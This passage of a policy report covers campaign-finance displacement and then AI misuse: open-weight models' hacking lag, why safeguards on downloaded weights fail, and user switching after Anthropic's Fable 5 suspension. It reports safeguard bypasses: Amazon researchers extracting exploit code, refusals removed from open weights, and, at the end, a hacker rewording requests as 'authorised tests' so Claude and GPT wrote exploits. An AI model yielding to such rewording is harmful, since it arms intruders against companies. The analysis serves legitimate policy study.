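On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court put part of this proposal into effect when it ruled six to three in *NRSC v. FEC* to strike down the limits on how much a national party could spend in coordination with its congressional candidates. Depending on the state, the limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that the only legitimate purpose of such limits is to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, and that the limits on gifts to candidates, the earmarking rules and public disclosure together already serve that purpose.

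The majority also worried about displacement. Election Judgments reproduces a passage in which the majority observes that PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle and parties only $2.7 billion, and warns of leaving parties with "second-tier status". That comparison exaggerates the gap because the PAC total includes platforms such as ActBlue and WinRed, which collect small donations online and pass them on to candidates. The total is almost four times the $4.2 billion of independent expenditures made outside the parties.

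Kagan's dissent makes the fullest case that letting parties spend freely on a candidate's bills defeats the purpose of limiting contributions to candidates. In her example, a presidential candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and all 50 state parties. One donor may then give the committee $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party, or $551,300 in all. The law allows state parties to transfer their share to the national party, and most soon do. Before the ruling, the national party could spend little of this money on the candidate's own bills. Now it can spend all of it that way, so the $7,000 limit is, in practice, about 79 times as high.

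The majority replies that the party, not the donor, decides where the money goes, and that a donor's hope alone is not a corrupt bargain. It adds that most states largely let parties coordinate freely, without evidence that this has led to corruption. That record is somewhat reassuring, but corrupt bargains are hard to detect, and a candidate for state office does not have 50 state parties to collect from. Johnson and Pardue make a similar comparison for contribution limits in general. Twelve states do not limit individual gifts to at least some candidates, and only two of these are among the ten jurisdictions with the most corruption convictions per capita. Two in ten is about what chance would produce if limits made no difference, and the number of convictions also depends on how hard prosecutors look for corruption.

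Kruzel reports that the Republican committees for the Senate and the House made nearly $56 million in coordinated expenditures in July and August 2026, more than $48 million above the old caps. The Democratic committees spent about $6 million. In Ohio, the NRSC spent about $11 million to support Senator Jon Husted, more than twice what his campaign committees had spent in the previous 18 months.

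But little of this money seems to have come back from outside groups. Richard Pildes, a campaign finance scholar whom Kruzel quotes, describes a party restructuring its own spending, because the same money buys more airtime for coordinated advertisements than for independent ones. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a tally of official filings, counts $3.69 billion of outside spending in the House and Senate races, compared with $3.33 billion that the candidates raised. The two parties' coordinated spending in July and August equals less than 2% of the outside total. The overall cost of the election did not fall either. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that advertising passed $12 billion, making this the first midterm to exceed a presidential cycle.

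The ruling came only four months before the election, when many donors had already made their plans, so 2026 is an early and incomplete test. The effect is also likely to be modest because the Court removed the limit on what parties may spend with candidates but kept the limits on what donors may give to parties. Johnson and Pardue, who predicted that the ruling would draw some money away from super PACs, calculate that a donor who has given the maximum to a candidate can multiply the effect about six times by also giving to the national party. A donor with $10 million to spend would still have to send most of it elsewhere. In *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), the lawyers Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues likewise expect parties to become more appealing and super PACs and nonprofits to remain popular.

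### Public money in return for limits

*Buckley* still allows spending limits as a condition of public funding, but this works only as long as candidates want the funding on those terms.

Every major-party presidential nominee from 1976 to 2004 accepted public funding for the general election. The nominee received a fixed grant and agreed to spend no private contributions on the campaign itself. In 2008 the grant was $84.1 million. John McCain accepted it, but Barack Obama declined it and raised more than $150 million in September alone. No major-party nominee has accepted the grant since. It had kept up with inflation, but the amount a popular candidate could raise privately had grown much faster. A nominee who accepted the grant was therefore at a disadvantage against an opponent who could spend several times as much.

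Arizona, Connecticut and Maine offer a similar deal, called "Clean Elections", to candidates for state office. Candidates qualify by collecting a number of small donations, then receive a lump sum and give up all other contributions. They risk being unable to respond if a privately funded opponent or an outside group outspends them. Arizona used to address this risk by giving them more public money as the spending against them rose, but the Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2011. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) lists the decision among several that protect the right to spend on elections. Since then, heavy outside spending has made the deal riskier for the candidates it was meant to attract.

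La Raja and Schaffner object to Clean Elections for a different reason. They argue that independent groups multiply because candidates can no longer take money from parties and business groups. They measure outside spending per dollar of contributions, which is a poor test of this claim because public funding reduces contributions by design. If private contributions fall by half and outside spending doesn't change, their measure doubles even though no money has moved to outside groups.

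They prefer Minnesota's approach, in which candidates accept a spending limit but parties can still campaign for them and coordinate with outside groups. The chair of the state's Democratic party told them that this makes the party the "central hub" of the campaign. The approach probably keeps more activity in organisations that voters know, but it loses part of the limit's benefit because the party and its allies can spend what the candidate has agreed not to.

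New York City restricts candidates' fundraising less. When La Raja and Schaffner wrote, the city matched small donations six to one, so a $50 gift was worth $350. Candidates could therefore keep raising private money and had more reason to seek it from ordinary residents. La Raja and Schaffner object that small donors are as ideological as large ones, so the money may be cleaner without coming from more moderate people.

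### What the more successful rules share

The rules that best limited displacement apply to an activity, whoever carries it out. Canada's cap covers almost anyone who spends $500 on regulated election activity. The American ban on soft money named particular organisations and transactions, so money could still flow through 527 groups.

The rules that limited displacement also count connected actors together. Without the rules on splitting, earmarking and coordination, a cap would limit only the size of each cheque or the spending of each organisation. These rules need prompt enforcement and penalties larger than the gain from breaking them. Vote Leave's fine did not exceed its gain.

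A rule can succeed without stopping every dollar if it makes the displaced money less useful. Higher advertising rates and the loss of contact with the candidate make money less useful when it moves to super PACs, and tracing makes it less useful to donors who wanted secrecy. The lawful route must also remain worth taking as the alternatives improve. The presidential grant did not remain worth taking, although nobody broke its rules.

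Finally, the limits on outsiders need to be proportionate to those on insiders. Ontario extended its cap to close a real timing gap, but it gave the governing party far more freedom than its critics and lost the cap altogether.

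## How capable are the models that anyone can download?

Misusers who move from a closed model to an open-weight one usually get a weaker tool. How much harm they do, compared with what they would have done with the closed model, depends partly on how much weaker it is. The best measurements of this gap come from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have concentrated on hacking, and they usually report how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

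### Hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In earlier internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's first test had 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding software flaws or breaking encryption. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually need a decade of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five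 months older.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek.

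AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulations. A model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task, and the step count doesn't show which. Later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. But AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

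The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

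AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

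They also tested the models' ability to write exploits, code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far each exploit gets. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

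Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any challenge in that suite. But K3 solved nothing in a harder suite that requires new vulnerability research on real targets. Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to a lack of hacking knowledge than to poor reliability over long tasks.

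By the end of the year, open-weight models had closed much of this distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. These defences include real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, K3.1 Pro completed three of ten runs and Mythos 5 completed two. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while downloadable models have become better at hacking.

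Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write exploits. The cut may have reduced that ability without preventing the match, since breaking into a network takes many other skills.

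### Why the estimates range from two months to eight

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the best US models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* has a difficulty δ, so that:

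probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, which gives each model a single score. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

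CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method and found a shorter lag. Several independent analysts have also estimated the lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and a developer writing as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, both use a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a hacking version of the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability.

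| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Closed model it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
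| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | – | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | – | 6–7 months | Barry |
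| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 months to almost seven, so much of the spread comes from the tests. The choice of benchmark matters most. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included two tests whose questions were not public. On a high-school mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A test on which every strong model gets a nearly perfect score makes a lag look shorter than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to the era that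 produced it, and that it is a mistake to compare models from all periods on one fixed set.

How far downloadable models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill tested, but the results for hacking are mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas Epoch AI's two indices show longer lags in hacking than in general ability.

AISI and CAISI also cap the tokens or messages a model may use in a test, but an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. One run with Opus 4.5 costs $85, which would buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help most when a model succeeds occasionally. If K3 completes the network attack once in ten tries, and the tries are independent, ten more would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failure could alert the defenders.

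Finally, a lag depends on the day someone calculates it. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Any such earlier progress would matter to a government tracking the technology, but people seeking to misuse AI could not have used those private models.

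### When the best closed models jump ahead

A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model reached the open-weight model's level, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's comparison gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The lag would still have been 3.4 months if the best closed model had scored 52.

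Progress in hacking has been uneven. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of 4 to 7 months could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. At that point, an attacker who had to switch to an open-weight model lost a great deal of hacking capability, since K3 scored 0 out of 41 and the leading models scored 20.

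K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the April jump took about seven months to reach a model that anyone can download. The lag was similar before and after, but an attacker who switched to a downloadable model in November found a far more capable one than an attacker who switched in August. A sudden jump at the frontier can therefore make a rule more effective for a while, but a single downloadable release can then remove much of that benefit.

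### Why safeguards don't bind people who download a model

Developers of closed models limit misuse partly through refusals trained into the weights and partly through filters, monitoring and account bans that they run separately. People who download a model's weights get only the trained refusals.

Models that anyone can download lack the provider's safeguards, which account for most of closed models' refusals on hacking tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of hacking tasks that serve both attackers and defenders, counted 5,614 refusals by closed models. The provider's filters, or an automatic switch to another model, produced 5,586 of them (99.5%).

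Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals, and even intact refusals don't block every request that could help an attacker. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreak prompts. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks.

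The ranking of open and closed models reverses when safeguards are on. *CyberDualEval* gave its three open-weight models threat scores between 59% and 64%. Five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky stages, while Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 22% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 41%. An attacker refused by a closed model therefore has good reason to switch to an open one, even if it has less raw ability.

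People who rent the hardware may still have some requests refused, because the hosting company can add its own filters. In *CyberDualEval*, a host's filter produced all the refusals recorded for one model, MiMo V2.6 Pro. There were only ten, so this safeguard has been limited so far.

### From capability lag to relative harm

The right way to estimate relative harm is to compare a downloadable model with a closed model whose safeguards are off. AISI and CAISI disabled the US models' system-level safeguards when they tested hacking ability.

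In July, K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If every successful attack does the same harm, K3's lower success rate alone reduces relative harm to about 0.15. The lack of monitoring raises it again, because an attacker can make more attempts before anyone intervenes. An attacker who could make six or seven times as many would do as much harm as with one of the best closed models, and low prices make that many affordable. These figures come from a handful of runs against an undefended network, so they illustrate the trade-off but are only a rough measure of it.

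K3.1 Pro completed three runs and Mythos 5 completed two, which suggests no reduction in harm at all. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and someone cut off from the best closed model of December would lose more. For difficult hacking, then, relative harm is probably well below 1 just after a jump in closed models and rises towards 1, or past it, as open-weight models catch up. The main benefit of a lag of several months is that it gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time.

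A weaker model may be less of a disadvantage in biological misuse than in exploit development. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%, a far smaller gap than in exploit development. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them. If novices already fail to get the most out of a model, a slightly weaker one may make little difference to their results.

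CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI measured willingness and detail rather than accuracy, so a long but wrong answer would count as a failure of safeguards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model called Beam with 12 open models, is more informative on one of its biology tests because it separately reports how often a model refuses and how often the answers it does give are correct.

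A biological weapon also requires laboratory work, which hacking does not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted five basic laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Laboratory work makes biological misuse rarer, but it hinders users of closed and open-weight models equally, so it has little effect on how harmful one is relative to the other. Monitoring affects that comparison more, because a project that lasts months gives the developer of a closed model many chances to notice a worrying pattern of questions. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones is also less useful than in hacking, since biological defences take longer to build.

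For novices, relative harm in biology could therefore exceed 1 even while open-weight models trail. The evidence for this is indirect. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities, and neither institute's 2026 studies estimate how far open-weight models lag in dangerous biological work. Losing access to the best model would probably set experts back more than novices, because experts can exploit its extra ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that skilled users can employ AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before.

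## Do users move when a regulated model is restricted?

The quality of the replacement matters only if people look for one. The clearest natural experiment so far began in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. Several companies publish figures on which AI models people use, so usage can be compared in the weeks before, during and after the shutdown.

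### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

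Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, anyone who wanted Fable for those tasks could switch to Kimi K2.7 without losing anything.

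On 26 June the government relaxed the order, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The general public had used Fable for a little over three days before losing access for almost nineteen.

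### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from competing companies and publishes how many tokens each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online article about the suspension, grouped these figures by vendor and found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7%. It concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

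| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
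| *Five Chinese vendors together* | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| *All eight vendors together* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| *Total tokens (trillions)* | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| *Anthropic's tokens (trillions)* | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The same numbers don't support this conclusion. Anthropic handled about 23% more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before Fable came out. Compared with launch week, it lost about 0.3 trillion tokens, while GLM gained roughly 1.9 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, that would account for only about a sixth of GLM's growth.

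Without the order, however, Anthropic might have kept growing. If it had kept its 20.7% share of the larger total, it would have handled 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week, 1 trillion more than it did. But that share comes from a week when many people were trying out a new model. At its pre-launch share of 19.1%, the shortfall is only about half a trillion.

The timing is also evidence against the suspension as the cause, because GLM's growth followed its own launch far more closely than Fable's removal. Fable disappeared on the evening of 12 June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In the three days between, GLM handled 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, less than its earlier average of 63 billion. It then jumped to 262 billion on the 16th and 600 billion on the 17th, before settling at around 330 billion. *Quantitative Analysis* places the release of GLM-5.2 one day after the ban, which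 makes the connection look closer than its own daily table supports. However, two of the three days were a weekend, and the older GLM-5.1 was a poor substitute for Fable, so some users may have been waiting for something better.

GLM-5.2 would have attracted attention whenever it was released. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, notes that Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models, seven points ahead of the next best. It also used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. A customer who switched from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 would therefore add to GLM's token count even while running the same number of tasks.

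The vendor table also shows GLM at zero in early June, although GLM had about 1.8% of the first week's tokens in the daily data. The table's later GLM figures match GLM-5.2 alone, so it seems to leave out the older model. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 1.3% in launch week to about 7%.

The shares also cover only eight vendors, and they add up to 100% in the first two weeks but 97% and 95% in the last two. Rescaling them to 100% in every week shrinks Anthropic's fall from 3.1 percentage points to 2.2. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, gives OpenRouter's own total for the week to 15 June as 47.1 trillion tokens, compared with 29 trillion in the table. The table counts only the tokens that users send, which may explain part of the gap.

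The suspension does not seem to have pushed people towards Chinese models in general, since the five Chinese vendors' combined share stayed between 66% and 68% all month (rescaling turns the small fall after launch week into a rise of about 1.5 points). GLM took share largely from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The coding company Kilo reports in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that MiniMax quickly promoted its downloadable weights after the shutdown, yet MiniMax's share fell from 15.6% to 11.3%. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens, twice what Anthropic lost, and anyone who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI was still using a regulated developer.

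Some people surely replaced Fable with GLM. The aggregate figures can't show how many, because Anthropic cut off everyone at once. If it had been able to block only foreign nationals, American users would have served as a comparison group. OpenRouter could approximate this comparison by tracking the customers who used Fable between 9 and 12 June and comparing them with other Anthropic customers.

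### Billing records and a second routing service

OpenRouter's users have already chosen to shop around, so they should be quicker to switch than most users. Records from other businesses cover a wider group and show even less switching.

Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks what American businesses pay for. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the suspension. It rose again to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August. Only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones, and 93.2% of those businesses also paid Anthropic. However, a company that kept its Claude subscription but moved half its work elsewhere would still count as paying Anthropic, so this measure would not show the move.

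The web-hosting company Vercel runs a routing service like OpenRouter's and measures how much each model is used. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April, and returned to 65% in July. The dip lasted exactly as long as the suspension, which could well have caused it. But Fable is Anthropic's most expensive model, so Anthropic would have lost some spending even if every Fable user had gone back to Opus 4.8.

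Fable was also a small part of Anthropic's sales. In its first four days on Vercel's service, it received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. After it returned, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

The figures that most strongly suggest switching come from Slash, another card company. Its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that Anthropic received 48% of Slash customers' spending on AI platforms in June and 68% in July, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 30%. Slash's index of total AI spending also fell by 39% in June and then doubled in July, which suggests that a few large customers dominate the sample. Taken at face value, the figures show money moving between two regulated developers, with about 2% going to everyone else in each month.

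Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that the share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points in June. If companies responded to the uncertainty at all, they seem to have added a second supplier and kept the first.

### Why a shutdown is a poor model of a safety rule

The order took the model away from everybody without notice, whatever they were using it for. None of the four laws described at the start would have done that. They place duties on developers, which a customer who writes marketing copy or fixes ordinary bugs will rarely notice.

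That should have produced more switching than a normal safety duty would, but other features of the episode should have reduced it. Anthropic told customers from the first day that it was working to restore access, so many had reason to wait. Few had built anything on the model, which was only three days old. Their easiest replacement was another Anthropic model they could already use. A permanent ban on a model that companies had used for a year would be a much harder test of whether users move.

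Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same weeks. Customers looking for the best American alternative therefore had less choice, which would have pushed people towards Chinese models for a reason unrelated to Anthropic.

What happened after Fable came back is closer to the effect of an ordinary safeguard. Anthropic says that the new filter flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, and that Opus 4.8 answers whatever Fable won't. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it says "carries real costs for us with customers". Both measures could send legitimate users elsewhere, and businesses have been slow to adopt Fable. Fable accounts for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers buy, while OpenAI's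 flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounts for 25% of the OpenAI tokens they buy.

Ramp blames the price, since Fable costs about $10 per million tokens, roughly twice as much as Sol. Its data can't separate the effect of price from that of the filter or the retention policy. But Anthropic's overall share of businesses kept rising, so customers who found Fable too expensive or too restrictive seem mostly to have used Anthropic's other models.

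### Price as the rival cause

Chinese AI models were already popular on OpenRouter before the suspension. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) dates from February, four months before the order.

The rise among American companies on the service also began well before June. Quartz (2026) reports that these companies sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, and more than 30% in every week since 8 February 2026. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that the open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models.

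The sharpest jump on Vercel's service came in May. Vercel reports that the average price of a token rose by almost 20% that month and DeepSeek's share of tokens went from under 1% to 17%. That share reached 22.6% in June, so about three-quarters of DeepSeek's rise over the two months happened before the government acted against Anthropic.

Businesses that have switched also cite cost. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash's technology chief called a Moonshot model "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", and that the start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools for DeepSeek's. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) quotes a founder who compares the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. Hwang adds that several American AI companies had moved from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, which made the cost more visible. Hwang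 also reports that firms such as Amazon, Uber and Walmart had begun to cap AI use or steer staff to cheaper models.

One set of figures fits the displacement story better. In early July, Quartz put the highest weekly Chinese share among American companies at 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, and Fortune gives a record of 58% by the middle of the month. If these figures are comparable, the share rose steeply in the weeks around the suspension, but they may not be, since they come from different analysts and two of them nearly overlap in time. The higher figures also date from after Fable's return. Habits formed during the shutdown could explain them, but so could GLM-5.2, which Vercel listed at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8.

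Safety rules could push users towards unregulated models if they made regulated ones more expensive. But reports, audits and incident notices can't explain a price gap as wide as 60% to 90%. American developers have also shown that they can narrow the gap. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that the effective price of a million tokens fell by 41% from its March peak, to $0.68, after OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. Most of the recent growth in volume has gone to those two companies' cheaper models, and still only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI use platforms offering open-weight models.

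### What attackers do when a model refuses

Almost all of this activity is legitimate, so it is weak evidence of the displacement rate in the break-even test, which counts harmful uses. A company that moves its customer service to DeepSeek has not displaced any harm. Misusers may behave quite differently, because they have more to lose from monitoring and run into refusals that ordinary customers never see. A criminal who expects a large ransom also may not care about prices that matter to a company making millions of requests.

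One unusually well-documented attacker kept using regulated developers' models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by the security firm OALABS, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions and leaving Claude to find weaknesses, write exploit code and collect data.

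In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got the model to comply by rewording the request less aggressively and stressing that the work was an authorised security test.

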